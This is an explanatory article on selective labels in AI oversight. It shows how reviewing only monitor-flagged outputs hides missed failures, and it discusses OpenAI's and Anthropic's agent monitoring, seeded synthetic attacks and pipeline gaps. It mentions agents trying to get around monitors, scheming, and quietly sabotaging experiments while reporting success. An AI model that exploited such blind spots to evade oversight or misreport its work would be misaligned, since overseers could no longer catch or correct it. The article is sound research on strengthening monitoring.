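# Selective Labels in AI Oversight: What Goes Unseen When Only Flagged Outputs Are Reviewed

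## What goes wrong when people review only flagged outputs?

Data has selective labels when an earlier decision determines which cases receive a label. Courts, banks and hospitals all produce such data. So does AI oversight when an automated monitor flags a small share of a system's outputs and people review only those. The reviewers have no verdicts on the other outputs, so they cannot work out how many failures the monitor missed.

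### The review pipeline

An *output* is one unit of model behaviour that a person could review, whether a single response, a whole conversation or the transcript of an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools). A *monitor*, which may be a trained classifier, a hand-written rule or another language model, scores every output and flags some of them. Reviewers read the flagged outputs and give each one a *label*, their verdict on whether it is a *failure*. A failure is an output that a competent reviewer applying the stated policy would judge harmful, wrong or forbidden.

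People review only flagged outputs because reading every output would take too long. If a model produces 1,000,000 outputs in a week and a reviewer needs a minute for each, reading them all would take nearly 17,000 hours. If the monitor flags 1,000 of them, reading those takes about 17 hours, which one person can manage in a few days.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) sets out the same division of labour as a formal protocol. An AI auditor screens answers using few resources, and every answer it flags goes to a judge for more resource-intensive review. The protocol also sends each unflagged answer to the judge with probability ρ > 0, so it excludes flag-only review, where ρ = 0.

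### What the review records contain

Suppose that in the week above, reviewers read all 1,000 flagged outputs and confirm 200 failures. We can sort the week's outputs into a four-cell table by whether the monitor flagged them and whether they were actually failures. M is the number of missed failures, meaning failures among the unflagged outputs.

| | Failure | Not a failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
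| Flagged | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Unflagged | M (unknown) | 999,000 − M (unknown) | 999,000 |
| Total | 200 + M (unknown) | 999,800 − M (unknown) | 1,000,000 |

The reviewers have filled in the whole top row, which covers the flagged outputs. They know only the total for the bottom row, which covers the unflagged outputs and holds 99.9% of the week's outputs. Each column's total includes a number from the bottom row, so they also don't know how many failures the model produced that week.

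Four quantities describe the situation, and three of them depend on M. *Precision* is the share of flagged outputs that are failures, here 200 / 1,000, or 20%. *Recall*, which medicine calls sensitivity, is the share of all failures that the monitor flags, or 200 / (200 + M). *Prevalence* is the share of all outputs that are failures, or (200 + M) / 1,000,000. The *miss rate among unflagged outputs* is the share of unflagged outputs that are failures, or M / 999,000. A few values of M show how widely the last three can vary.

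| Missed failures (M) | Precision | Recall | Prevalence | Miss rate among unflagged outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100% | 0.020% | 0% |
| 50 | 20% | 80% | 0.025% | 0.005% |
| 1,800 | 20% | 10% | 0.200% | 0.180% |
| 19,800 | 20% | 1% | 2.000% | 1.982% |

Every row is consistent with the review records. Reviewers could have received these 1,000 flagged outputs, including 200 failures, whether the monitor caught every failure or only one in a hundred.

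The miss rate in the last column is easy to confuse with one minus recall. The miss rate divides M by all the unflagged outputs, while one minus recall divides it by all the failures, so the miss rate is far smaller when failures are rare. With 1,800 missed failures, about one unflagged output in 555 is a failure, even though the monitor has missed nine failures out of ten.

When failures are common, the failure rate among unflagged outputs can instead be higher than the share of failures that go unflagged. Broemeling (2011), in *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, works through a study of an exercise stress test for coronary artery disease. All 1,465 people also had an angiogram, which served as the definitive examination, so all four cells have numbers. The stress test missed about 20% of the people with the disease, but about 39% of the people who tested negative had it.

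### Precision and misses

Broemeling rated that stress test accurate by its precision (called positive predictive value in medicine) but inaccurate by its results among people who tested negative. Only a study that examined both the people who tested positive and those who tested negative could have shown this difference.

The formula for precision doesn't include M, the number of misses, so knowing precision doesn't narrow M down. Suppose the team in the running example raises the monitor's threshold so that it flags only the 100 highest-scoring outputs from the same week, and reviewers confirm 95 of them as failures. Precision rises from 20% to 95%. But the other 105 failures that reviewers used to see now go unflagged, so recall falls from 200 / (200 + M) to 95 / (200 + M), a drop of more than half whatever M is. A team tracking only precision would record an improvement. Low precision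 isn't evidence of misses either, since the original monitor may be catching every failure despite its 20% precision.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) reports an example in which a language model labelled job postings as remote or not. When the model called a posting remote, it was almost always right, so a researcher who read a sample of the flagged postings would have stopped checking. The errors that mattered for the analysis were the remote postings that the model failed to flag. The paper addresses both how many postings were missed and which ones, and both questions also apply to monitors. A monitor that misses 1,800 failures spread thinly over every kind of request has a different problem from one that misses 1,800 failures in a single language.

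A system can flag many cases and still miss most of the ones it is meant to catch. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites an outside validation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely deployed hospital warning system. The model raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those who had sepsis. The validators could calculate the 67% only because they knew which patients without an alert had sepsis.

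### Verification bias and the direction of the error

Medical researchers studied this problem decades before anyone monitored a language model. Ransohoff and Feinstein described it in 1978 as work-up bias, and Begg and Greenes analyzed it in 1983 as *verification bias*. The bias arises when a test's result determines who gets the definitive examination that would show whether the test was right. Prostate cancer screening is a typical case. Cronin and Vickers explain in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (2008) that doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose level of prostate-specific antigen, a protein in the blood, is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml. Little is therefore known about cancer in men below the threshold.

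Dropping the unexamined cases from such data, or counting them as healthy, can inflate the estimate of sensitivity, or recall. Cronin and Vickers give the example of a hypothetical screening programme with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those turn out to have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those turn out to have cancer. Dropping everyone without a biopsy gives a sensitivity of 50 / 55, or 91%. Counting them as healthy gives the same figure, because it doesn't change the number of cancers in either group. Scaling each group's biopsy results up to the size of the group gives 57%.

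A little algebra shows why the error runs in this direction. Let R be the true recall, and suppose that people examine a share *a* of the flagged failures and a share *b* of the missed ones. Among the failures that they examine, the apparent recall is

aR / (aR + b(1 − R)),

which is larger than R whenever *a* is larger than *b* and the monitor misses anything at all. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe the same tilt: when only patients with a positive test get the definitive examination, sensitivity comes out too high, and specificity (the share of healthy people whom the test clears) comes out too low. Under flag-only review *b* is zero and the expression equals 1. Any monitor that catches at least one failure then has an apparent recall of 100%, however bad it is.

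In the running example, dropping the 999,000 unread outputs gives a recall of 200 / 200, and so does counting them as safe. But specificity is 0% if the unread outputs are dropped, because the monitor had flagged every harmless output that anyone read, and 99.92% if they are all counted as safe.

Reviewing only flagged outputs does not bias the estimate of precision. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, point out that when the test result alone decides who gets the definitive examination, the predictive values, which include precision, stay unbiased, but sensitivity and specificity do not. So the 20% is a sound measure of precision. The estimate would still be unbiased if reviewers had read a random half of the flagged outputs, but not if they had picked the ones that looked worst.

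### Bail, loans and the name "selective labels"

The term "selective labels" comes from separate research on judges' pretrial decisions. In the United States, a judge decides whether to release a defendant or hold them in jail until trial. The law presumes defendants innocent, so, as Liu and colleagues note, judges should detain those at greatest risk of failing to appear or committing another crime. Researchers want to know whether an algorithm could predict that risk better than judges do.

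Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) identified the obstacle in *The Selective Labels Problem*. We can observe whether a defendant returns to court only if the judge releases him. If the judge jailed a man whom the algorithm would have released, no record can show whether the judge or the algorithm was right. The paper works around this with a method called contraction, which exploits differences between decision-makers. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, credits the 2017 paper with coining the term "selective labels", though *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives it and another 2017 paper, by Kleinberg and colleagues, joint credit for formalising the problem.

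D'Amour, a researcher at Google DeepMind, calls the problem ubiquitous. As a student, he advised a company that wanted to use machine learning for small loans. Human loan officers had made the past decisions, and repayment data existed only for the loans they had approved. He could check the model's decision to reject a loan that an officer had approved, but not its decision to approve one that an officer had rejected, because that loan was never made.

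A team that replaces its monitor faces the same asymmetry. If the new monitor flags only some of the outputs the old one flagged, the team can use the old labels to see which confirmed failures it would miss. If it flags outputs the old monitor did not, those outputs have no labels, so the team cannot tell from its records whether the new flags are real failures or false alarms. The visible and invisible errors also harm different people. In D'Amour's case, a bad loan hurt the lender and showed up in the data, while a wrongful refusal hurt the applicant and did not. In AI oversight, a false alarm wastes a minute of a reviewer's time and is recorded. A missed failure is more likely to hurt a user or bystander, and it does not appear in the review records.

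### An unflagged output is usually still in the log

When a judge denies bail, jailing the defendant prevents the event that would have supplied the label. In AI oversight, the label can usually still be obtained, because the unflagged output remains in a log and a reviewer could read it and judge whether it was a failure.

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) formally separates tasks in which the decision affects the outcome from tasks in which it does not, and applies the term "selective labels" only to the first kind. This excludes labels assigned by human annotators, since the decision does not change what they are judging. Under that strict usage, flag-only review would need another name. The broader usage seems reasonable, because flag-only review leaves the same gap in the data, with a case getting a label only if an earlier decision went one way. But medicine is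 the closer parallel, because a scan's result does not change whether the patient has a tumour.

Some AI systems do resemble bail decisions. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) discusses a design in which a gate decides which candidate interactions the system carries out, and it refers to the selective-labels problem by name. Interactions that the gate suppresses have no outcomes to observe.

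Even in medicine, the missing examination is often hard to carry out. De Groot and colleagues give the example of PET scans used to look for distant metastases in patients with cancer of the oesophagus. Doctors can biopsy a hotspot, but a clean scan shows no site to biopsy. In other cases the examination is too dangerous. Doctors now consider it unethical to perform invasive angiography on patients at low risk of a pulmonary embolism.

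Stored transcripts present neither obstacle. Deleted logs and privacy commitments can make some outputs unavailable, but otherwise the bottom row of the table is blank because nobody reviewed those outputs. The review procedure gives every unflagged output a zero probability of review, which violates a condition statisticians call positivity. Whoever runs the procedure can raise that probability. At a minute per output, labeling 1,000 of the 999,000 unflagged outputs would take about 17 more hours.

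## Why can no reweighting recover failures that nobody reviewed?

Statisticians often work with data in which some cases were more likely than others to get a label. They usually correct for this with *inverse-probability weighting*, which counts a labelled case more heavily the smaller its chance of getting a label was. The correction works when every case had some chance of getting a label. Under flag-only review, 999,000 of the week's 1,000,000 outputs had no chance, so no choice of weights can recover the failures among them.

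### How the weighting works

Suppose reviewers read a random sample of one in fifty outputs from one group. Each output they read represents itself and 49 others, so each failure they find counts as 50. If they read every output in another group, each failure there counts as one. In general, a reviewed output gets a weight of 1 divided by its *review probability*, the chance that the review procedure would select it for a person to read.

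To see why this gives the right total, number the outputs from 1 to N. For output i, let yᵢ be 1 if it is a failure and 0 if not. Let rᵢ be 1 if a person reviews it and 0 if not, and let pᵢ be its review probability. The estimated number of failures is

the sum of rᵢyᵢ / pᵢ over all the outputs with pᵢ > 0.

Only rᵢ is random. It equals 1 with probability pᵢ, so its average over many repetitions of the procedure is pᵢ. A failure therefore adds pᵢ × (1 / pᵢ) = 1 to the estimate on average. For example, a failure with a one-in-fifty chance of review adds 50 if it is reviewed and 0 otherwise. Harmless outputs add nothing whether or not anyone reads them. So if every pᵢ is positive, the expected estimate equals the number of failures, however good or bad the monitor is.

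*TensorBound* (2026), a study of one kind of fault in the software that compiles and runs AI models, used an initial filter that kept 780 records and excluded 6,729. Human reviewers confirmed 264 faults among the 780, then read a sample of 600 exclusions and found four more. Each sampled exclusion represents 6,729 / 600, or about 11.2, so the four represent about 45 missed faults. That puts the filter's recall at 264 / (264 + 45), or about 85%, with a wide interval of 70% to 95% because the sample contained only four faults. If the reviewers had read none of the exclusions, the same formula would have put recall at 100%.

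The derivation breaks down for a failure with a review probability of zero. Its rᵢ is always 0, so it never enters the sum. A larger weight can't recover it, because there is no verdict to weight. The expected estimate is therefore the true number of failures minus those that had no chance of review.

In the running example, the 1,000 flagged outputs have a review probability of one and the other 999,000 have a review probability of zero. Each reviewed output therefore gets a weight of 1, and the estimate is 200, which is too low by M, the number of missed failures. If reviewers had read a random half of the flagged outputs, they would have found about 100 failures, counted each one twice and again estimated about 200.

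Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove the same result for recommender systems and other software that learns from logs of its past choices. They show that the error in the weighted estimate equals the negative of the reward from actions that the logging system never took. They also stress that this error is bias, so neither techniques for stabilizing the weights nor an infinite amount of data removes it.

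In their example, rewards range from −1 to 0, with a good policy worth −0.1 and a bad one worth −0.7. Suppose that 60% of the time the bad policy takes actions that never appear in the log, and that each would earn −1. Those actions contribute −0.6 to its value of −0.7. The weighted estimate omits them, so it values the bad policy at −0.1, the same as the good one. Omitting an action has the same effect as giving it a reward of zero, the highest possible here. Similarly, when a team counts failures, an unread output adds zero to the count, as a harmless one would.

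### Two worlds with the same records

Perhaps some cleverer estimator could succeed where weighting fails. Two imagined worlds are enough to show that none can.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged outputs, all read | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Confirmed failures | 200 | 200 |
| Unflagged outputs, none read | 999,000 | 999,000 |
| Missed failures | 0 | 1,800 |
| Recall | 100% | 10% |

Both worlds contain the same million outputs with the same monitor scores, and reviewers give the same 1,000 verdicts. The worlds differ only in the correct verdicts on 1,800 outputs that nobody reads, so their review records are identical.

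Any method for estimating recall calculates its estimate from the records, and the records are the same in World A and World B, so the estimate is the same too. An estimate of 100% is correct in World A but off by 90 percentage points in World B. An estimate of 55% is off by 45 points in both, and no method can guarantee a smaller error across the two. Adding randomness to the method doesn't help, since its estimates would follow the same distribution in each world.

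More weeks of the same review don't help either. A year would produce 52,000 verdicts, and year-long versions of World A and World B would fit them equally well. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, make the equivalent point about classifiers. As the sample grows, the error rate a team measures on labelled cases approaches the true error rate among labelled cases, which can differ from the rate in the whole population.

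*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) states the general version. Unless we restrict how cases come to get labels, the data are consistent with any share of positives, from 0 to 1, among the unlabelled cases of each kind, and that share can vary in any way from one kind to the next. The share is zero everywhere in World A and averages 0.18% in World B.

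Telling the worlds apart takes either new labels or an assumption about the outputs that have none. Reading the right 1,800 unread outputs in the log would show a team which world it was in, but that is review, and it adds labels to the records. The team could instead give the text to a second language model, but then it would have to assume that the second model's verdicts match a reviewer's.

Adding monitors leaves fewer outputs unreviewed, but reweighting still can't recover the failures among them. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compares nine sets of human and language-model decisions about which records to keep for a literature review. The researchers verified 316 records as eligible. All nine sets kept 84 of these, while seven were each kept by only one set. But the researchers could verify a record only if at least one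 of four original workflows had passed it on, so, as they acknowledge, their data can't show how many eligible records all four missed. A single human reviewer found six of those seven records. Without that reviewer, the study would have counted 310 eligible records, with no evidence in its data that the other six existed.

### Worst-case bounds

The records still limit M to between 0 and 999,000, so the week's failures number between 200 and 999,200. Recall, which is 200 divided by that total, lies between 0.02% and 100%, and prevalence lies between 0.02% and 99.92%. These *worst-case bounds* require no assumption about the unread outputs, and they can't be tighter without one, because every whole number in the range for M fits the records. Liu, Molinari and Velez trace this way of reasoning about missing data to 1989 work by the economist Charles Manski.

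The gap between the two bounds on prevalence is 99.9 percentage points, the share of outputs that nobody read. More weeks of flag-only review don't narrow it, and reading a few hand-picked unflagged outputs barely does. If reviewers read 1,000 of them and found no failures, the upper bound on the total number of failures would fall from 999,200 to 998,200.

Nobody running such a system would believe that nearly every output is a failure, but their reasons come from outside the review records, perhaps from general experience with the model or a lack of complaints from users. A team can narrow the bounds by adding such beliefs as explicit assumptions, but the narrower bounds are only as reliable as those assumptions.

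### Ignorability and positivity

Weighting by recorded features depends on two conditions. *Ignorability* means that, among outputs with the same recorded features, failures and harmless outputs are equally likely to be reviewed. *Positivity* means that every kind of output in the population has some chance of being reviewed.

In their work on automated decision systems, Liu and colleagues list ignorability (also called unconfoundedness) and positivity (also called overlap) among the standard assumptions of causal inference. Comparing two treatments requires that everyone have some chance of receiving either one. Counting failures requires only that every output have some chance of being reviewed, so outputs that are always reviewed cause no difficulty.

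A fixed score threshold satisfies ignorability and violates positivity. The score alone determines whether an output is reviewed, so among outputs with the same score, failures are no more or less likely to be reviewed than other outputs. But an output below the threshold has no chance of being reviewed. Imbens and Lemieux (2008), in *Regression discontinuity designs*, describe the same combination in studies where a cutoff decides who enters a programme, such as a summer school that is compulsory for pupils below a certain test score. They write that ignorability then holds "in a trivial manner" while overlap (positivity) "is fundamentally violated", which makes extrapolation unavoidable.

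They cope by asking a narrower question. Pupils just above and just below the cutoff are probably similar, so researchers can estimate the programme's effect at the cutoff with very little extrapolation. A team could likewise infer that outputs just below its threshold fail about as often as those just above it. That tells the team little about the hundreds of thousands of outputs far below, and Imbens and Lemieux warn that their design can't give an overall average without strong assumptions.

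*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, by De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, argues that standard corrections often fail under selective labels even when the data includes everything the decision-maker saw. The threshold case also explains this failure. Recording everything the judge knew would secure ignorability, but the defendants whom judges find easiest to reject would still have no chance of release, so their cases would never get a label. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail.

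De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the consequences with data from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children. The county learns whether a child is placed outside the home only if a call worker decides to investigate. The researchers built a partly artificial version of the data in which only calls with a predicted chance of investigation above 90% could have an investigation or a placement. They set the outcomes for all other calls to negative, so they knew the right answers there. A model trained on the investigated calls did well on those calls but badly on the rest, and the researchers could see this only when they included the other calls in the test.

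An analyst might try to restore positivity by leaving the monitor's score out of the recorded features. Reviewers read one output in every 1,000 overall, so each reviewed output would count as 1,000, and the 200 confirmed failures would become 200,000. Estimated recall would be 0.1%. But this breaks ignorability, because the score affects review and is presumably related to failure. The 200,000 figure would be right only if flagged outputs failed no more often than unflagged ones, in which case the monitor would be useless. The same records give 200 failures with the score included and 200,000 without it, and they don't show whether either number is close.

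Software can also hide the violation. If an analyst fits a smooth curve to the review decisions and ignores the actual threshold, the curve may give unflagged outputs small positive probabilities of review. A flagged output near the threshold might then get a fitted probability of one half and count double, to stand in for outputs just below the threshold that nobody has read. Whether the violation stays hidden can depend on an arbitrary software setting. *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) gives a small example with one empty group, where a random forest (a flexible prediction method) produces usable probabilities if each of its final groupings must contain at least ten cases. Lowering that minimum to five can cause a division by zero on the same data.

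### When reviewers sometimes open unflagged outputs

Few teams follow flag-only review perfectly. A reviewer may open an unflagged output out of curiosity, or because it sits next to a flagged one. These reviews could raise some review probabilities above zero, but they rarely make the reweighted estimate useful.

Zivich and colleagues distinguish two reasons a group may have no observations. A structural violation means the group had no chance of being in the data, while a chance violation means the sample happens to contain nobody from a group that could have appeared. *On Adaptive Propensity Score Truncation in Causal Inference* (2017) cites a small study of daily aspirin in which, by chance, nobody aged 31 to 35 took the drug. A larger study would probably fill that gap. *A framework for causal inference in the presence of extreme inverse probability weights* (2020) points out that a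 larger sample alone doesn't fix a structural gap, and neither does a better model of the probabilities or even knowing their true values.

Zivich and colleagues note that the data alone may not show which kind of gap it contains, but a team that runs its own review procedure can look up the rule for selecting outputs. If the rule sends only flagged outputs to reviewers, the gap is structural.

Very small review probabilities also make estimates unreliable. Suppose that every unflagged output in World B, with its 1,800 missed failures a week, has the same one-in-100,000 chance of being reviewed, so reviewers read about ten a week. They will find one of the missed failures about once every 56 weeks. That failure counts as 100,000, so the estimated total for that week jumps to 100,200. In nearly all other weeks, the estimate is 200. The estimates have the correct long-run average of 2,000,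 but no single week's estimate is close to it. *Incremental causal effects* (2021) warns that near-violations of this kind can have "disastrous effects" on estimates.

Real browsing is harder to correct for than this, because nobody knows each output's probability of being opened, and the probabilities are unlikely to be equal. Suppose reviewers open 100 unflagged outputs one week and confirm ten failures. If the 100 were a random draw, the ten would imply about 99,900 missed failures, but if reviewers opened them because users had complained, the ten could be all there are. The records are consistent with any number of missed failures from 10 to 998,910.

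The team also cannot recover the review probabilities afterwards if reviewers acted on things that nobody wrote down. Liu and colleagues give the example of a judge who responds to a defendant's demeanour. A reviewer might similarly respond to a half-remembered incident or an odd turn of phrase. Choosing outputs this way breaks ignorability. It may also violate positivity, because reviewers may never pick any outputs in some languages or from some customer accounts.

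| How reviewers choose outputs | Ignorability | Positivity |
|---|---|---|
| Everything above a fixed score | Holds | Fails |
| Everything above a fixed score, plus whatever catches their eye | Usually fails | Uncertain |
| Everything above a fixed score, plus a random draw from the rest | Holds | Holds |

The random draw in the last row also makes every review probability known, so nobody has to estimate it.

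### What flag-only records do establish

Weighting can correct for uneven review among flagged outputs. Suppose reviewers had time for only 550 of the 1,000 flagged outputs. They read the 500 with the highest scores and a random 50 of the other 500, and confirmed 180 failures in the first group and two in the second. Failures make up 182 of the 550 outputs they read, or 33%, which overstates the monitor's precision because they read a larger share of the high-scoring outputs. Each output in the second group had a one-in-ten chance of review, so its two failures count as 20. The weighted total is 200 failures among the 1,000 flagged outputs, for an estimated precision of 20%.

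Sachdeva and colleagues show that restricting attention to the region with positive probabilities removes the bias in their setting too, but the answer then covers only that region. *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) says that the restriction is valid but answers a different scientific question, and that applying the result to the whole population assumes the two regions are alike. For a monitor, that would mean assuming unflagged outputs also fail 20% of the time.

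Flag-only records can also support some comparisons between monitors. The team that raised its threshold and kept 95 of the 200 confirmed failures knows that its new recall is exactly 47.5% of its old recall, because the unknown total number of failures cancels in the ratio.

When a new monitor flags some outputs that the old one didn't, the old labels still put bounds on its precision. Suppose it flags 900 outputs, of which the old monitor had flagged 600, and 150 of those 600 are labeled as failures. The other 300 could all be harmless or all be failures, so the new monitor's precision is between 17% and 50%. Finding the exact figure would mean reading those 300, which would take about five hours.

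The original monitor's records are enough to show that its precision is 20% and that the model produced at least 200 failures. This lower bound rises whenever someone confirms a missed failure, however they found it. If user complaints led reviewers to confirm 50 missed failures, the total would be at least 250 and recall at most 80%. If nobody complained, recall could still be 10%.

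## What do AI developers review, and how do they look for missed failures?

OpenAI and Anthropic use AI agents for much of their internal work, including safety research and model training, and both have published figures on how they monitor those agents. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), describes the usual arrangement. A separate AI model monitors the agent, and both the model and the human reviewers work "offline", after the agent has acted. GovAI knew of no other companies that had published information about such monitoring.

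People at both companies read a tiny share of the transcripts. The companies also test their monitors on known failures that an employee reported or someone planted. These checks provide labels that flag-only review can't, but only for failures that someone noticed or thought to invent.

### How many transcripts reach a person

In March 2026 OpenAI described the monitor for its internal coding agents. By then, according to the news site SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor had run for five months and covered tens of millions of trajectories, OpenAI's word for transcripts of an agent's work. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rarer and more serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming.

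*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, infers that OpenAI escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of trajectories for review. The range is wide because the total number of trajectories is given only as "tens of millions". The 1,000 alerts would be 0.01% of 10 million trajectories but 0.001% of 100 million. The share for ordinary work is lower, because many of the alerts came from red-teaming, in which staff provoke misbehaviour on purpose.

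An alert means only that the monitor flagged something, so the 1,000 alerts aren't 1,000 confirmed failures. The zero at the highest severity is also a count of alerts. OpenAI would see zero if its agents never schemed, or if they schemed and the monitor couldn't recognise it.

Anthropic's pipeline has an extra automated stage between flagging and human review. According to figures Pistillo and colleagues compiled from Anthropic's publications, the offline monitor flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, or roughly 100,000 a week. Automated filters and AI-written summaries narrow these down, and people review about 50 trajectories a week. A blog post, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 risk report* (2026), also gives the figure of 50. It describes the second stage as a filter for false positives and the reviewers as AI control researchers, who work on keeping untrusted AI systems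 in check.

Anthropic doesn't report how many transcripts the monitor checks, so Pistillo and colleagues estimate the total from the number it flags. If the 100,000 transcripts flagged each week are one or two in every thousand, the monitor checks 50 to 100 million a week. On that estimate, people read about one transcript in every one to two million.

| | Count | Share of monitored transcripts | Basis |
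|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, over five months** | | | |
| Monitored | Tens of millions | 100% | Reported by OpenAI |
| Moderate-severity alerts | About 1,000 | 0.001% to 0.01% | Count reported, share inferred by Apollo |
| Highest-severity alerts in real work | 0 | 0% | Reported by OpenAI |
| **Anthropic, per week** | | | |
| Monitored | 50 to 100 million | 100% | Inferred by Apollo |
| Flagged | About 100,000 | 0.1% to 0.2% | Reported by Anthropic |
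| Reviewed by a person | About 50 | 0.00005% to 0.0001% | Count reported, share inferred by Apollo |

Apollo's arithmetic is correct, but it combines numbers from separate Anthropic documents, so the result holds only if the 50 reviews and the 100,000 flags come from the same traffic. Pistillo and colleagues add that the figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Elsewhere in the report, they say more cautiously that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity.

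In the running example, reviewers read all 1,000 flagged outputs, so they at least knew the monitor's precision. At Anthropic, people review only about 50 of the 100,000 transcripts flagged each week. Those 50 aren't a random sample, because the second stage tries to discard false positives. The share of real failures among them therefore can't be used to estimate the first monitor's precision.

The second stage can also miss failures that the first one caught. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 transcripts flagged each week were real failures. People review only 50 of the flagged transcripts, so at least 95% of those failures would go unseen. If only 20 of the 100,000 were real failures, which the published counts also allow, reviewers could see all of them.

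### Checking the monitor against employees' reports

OpenAI says its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported through internal channels, and that it found additional incidents, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. This was a real test of the monitor, because a single reported failure without a flag would have proved that it misses some failures.

What the test measures is recall on the failures that employees notice and report. Let q be the share of all failures that employees report. Then

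overall recall = q × (recall on reported failures) + (1 − q) × (recall on unreported failures).

In OpenAI's result, recall is 100% for the failures employees reported and unknown for the rest. If employees report 5% of failures, overall recall could be anywhere from 5% to 100%.

Suppose that in the running example employees reported 20 failures during the week and the monitor had flagged all 20. Those 20 would be among the 200 failures reviewers had already confirmed. They would be consistent with both World A, where the monitor missed nothing, and World B, where it missed 1,800 failures.

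Employees don't come across failures purely by chance, which weakens the evidence from the monitor's twenty out of twenty. If they did, a perfect score would be strong evidence, because a monitor with 86% recall would get one only about one time in 20, and a monitor with 10% recall almost never would. Someone whose agent deletes the wrong files will probably notice and complain, and a monitor can easily spot the deletion too. If an agent introduces a subtle error into an experiment and reports success, both the employee and the monitor may miss it. GovAI makes this objection, writing that OpenAI's result "tells us little if employees only catch obvious cases of misbehavior". The additional incidents that the monitor found are evidence that employees don't catch everything.

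Anthropic also relies on employees to notice failures. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) lists informal monitoring during ordinary internal use among the company's safeguards. Like user complaints, employees' observations can only raise the known minimum number of failures.

### Planting known failures

Both companies also test their monitors with what GovAI calls synthetic attacks. Staff create transcripts containing the kind of harmful action that a misaligned AI (one pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) might take, then check whether the monitor flags them. Staff already know that these *seeded failures* are failures, so each has a label whether or not the monitor flags it. If the monitor flags 80 of 100, its estimated recall is 80%.

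The share of seeded failures that a monitor catches estimates its recall on similar failures. If a monitor catches 95% of blatant failures and 20% of subtle ones, a test containing mostly blatant failures will overstate its recall on a model that produces mostly subtle ones.

| | Monitor's recall | Share of seeded failures | Share of real failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 95% | 80% | 10% |
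| Subtle | 20% | 20% | 90% |
| **Recall on the whole mix** | | **80%** | **27.5%** |

A team that trusted the 80% detection rate would divide its 200 confirmed failures by 0.8, get a total of 250 and conclude that the monitor had missed 50. The true total would be about 730, with about 530 missed. Planting 10,000 failures in the same proportions would make the 80% estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

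The team could get a more accurate estimate by calculating recall separately for blatant and subtle failures. With these numbers, about 69 of the 200 confirmed failures would be blatant and 131 subtle. Dividing 69 by 0.95 and 131 by 0.2 gives a total of about 730 failures, which is correct. But this works only if the seeded subtle failures are as hard to catch as the real ones. It also can't count a kind of failure that the monitor never flags, because there would be no confirmed failures of that kind to scale up.

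So the test depends on how closely the seeded failures resemble real ones, which is hard to check. A team can compare its seeds with failures it has already found, but those are mostly ones that its monitor or employees were able to notice. The seeds are supposed to represent the failures that were missed, and the team has no examples of those to compare them with.

Testers can make a test more realistic by planting the failure in a real transcript. Pistillo and colleagues report that Apollo has done this in outside tests of Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Codex auto-review, two systems that automatically check agents' actions. Apollo inserted failures of varying severity into real agent trajectories and measured what the monitors missed. The surrounding work is real, but testers still choose the failures. Agents have sometimes tried to get around their monitors, and these tests cover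 only the attempts that their designers thought of.

Seeded failures can test for something that hasn't happened yet, which employee reports and reviews of past outputs can't do. For example, if no agent has ever sabotaged safety research, a company can't use old transcripts to find out whether its monitor would notice.

### Testing every stage, including the human one

GovAI's main criticism is that Anthropic reports how often the monitor flags synthetic attacks but not how often those attacks reach a human reviewer. Filters between the monitor and the reviewer can discard a transcript that the monitor correctly flagged.

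The difference could be large, since a failure has to survive every stage before anyone acts on it. The chance of that is

(share of activity monitored) × (share flagged) × (share that survives the filters) × (share that reviewers recognise),

with each share taken among the failures that survived the stage before. Suppose the four shares are 95%, 90%, 50% and 80%. A company that published only the second would report 90%, while the pipeline as a whole would catch 34%.

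GovAI recommends that companies publish:

- the fraction of outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the fraction of synthetic attacks that reach human review
- the fraction of those that reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

It also asks companies to make their synthetic attacks resemble plausible real ones, since the second and third figures mean little otherwise. In the example above, the first three figures would be 95%, 45% and 80%, and an outsider could multiply them to get the 34%. GovAI's recommendations don't include reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts.

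Pistillo and colleagues propose a single figure for the whole pipeline. A company would plant flaws, such as a code change containing a backdoor, across all of its agents' activity and report the share that got past both the monitors and the human reviewers. In the same example, that share would be 66%. Unlike feeding transcripts straight to the monitor, planting flaws everywhere would also reveal places where no monitor was running.

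One paper focuses on the human reviewers downstream of the monitors because there seems to be no published test of them. It quotes Anthropic as saying that the company "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps", and notes that OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

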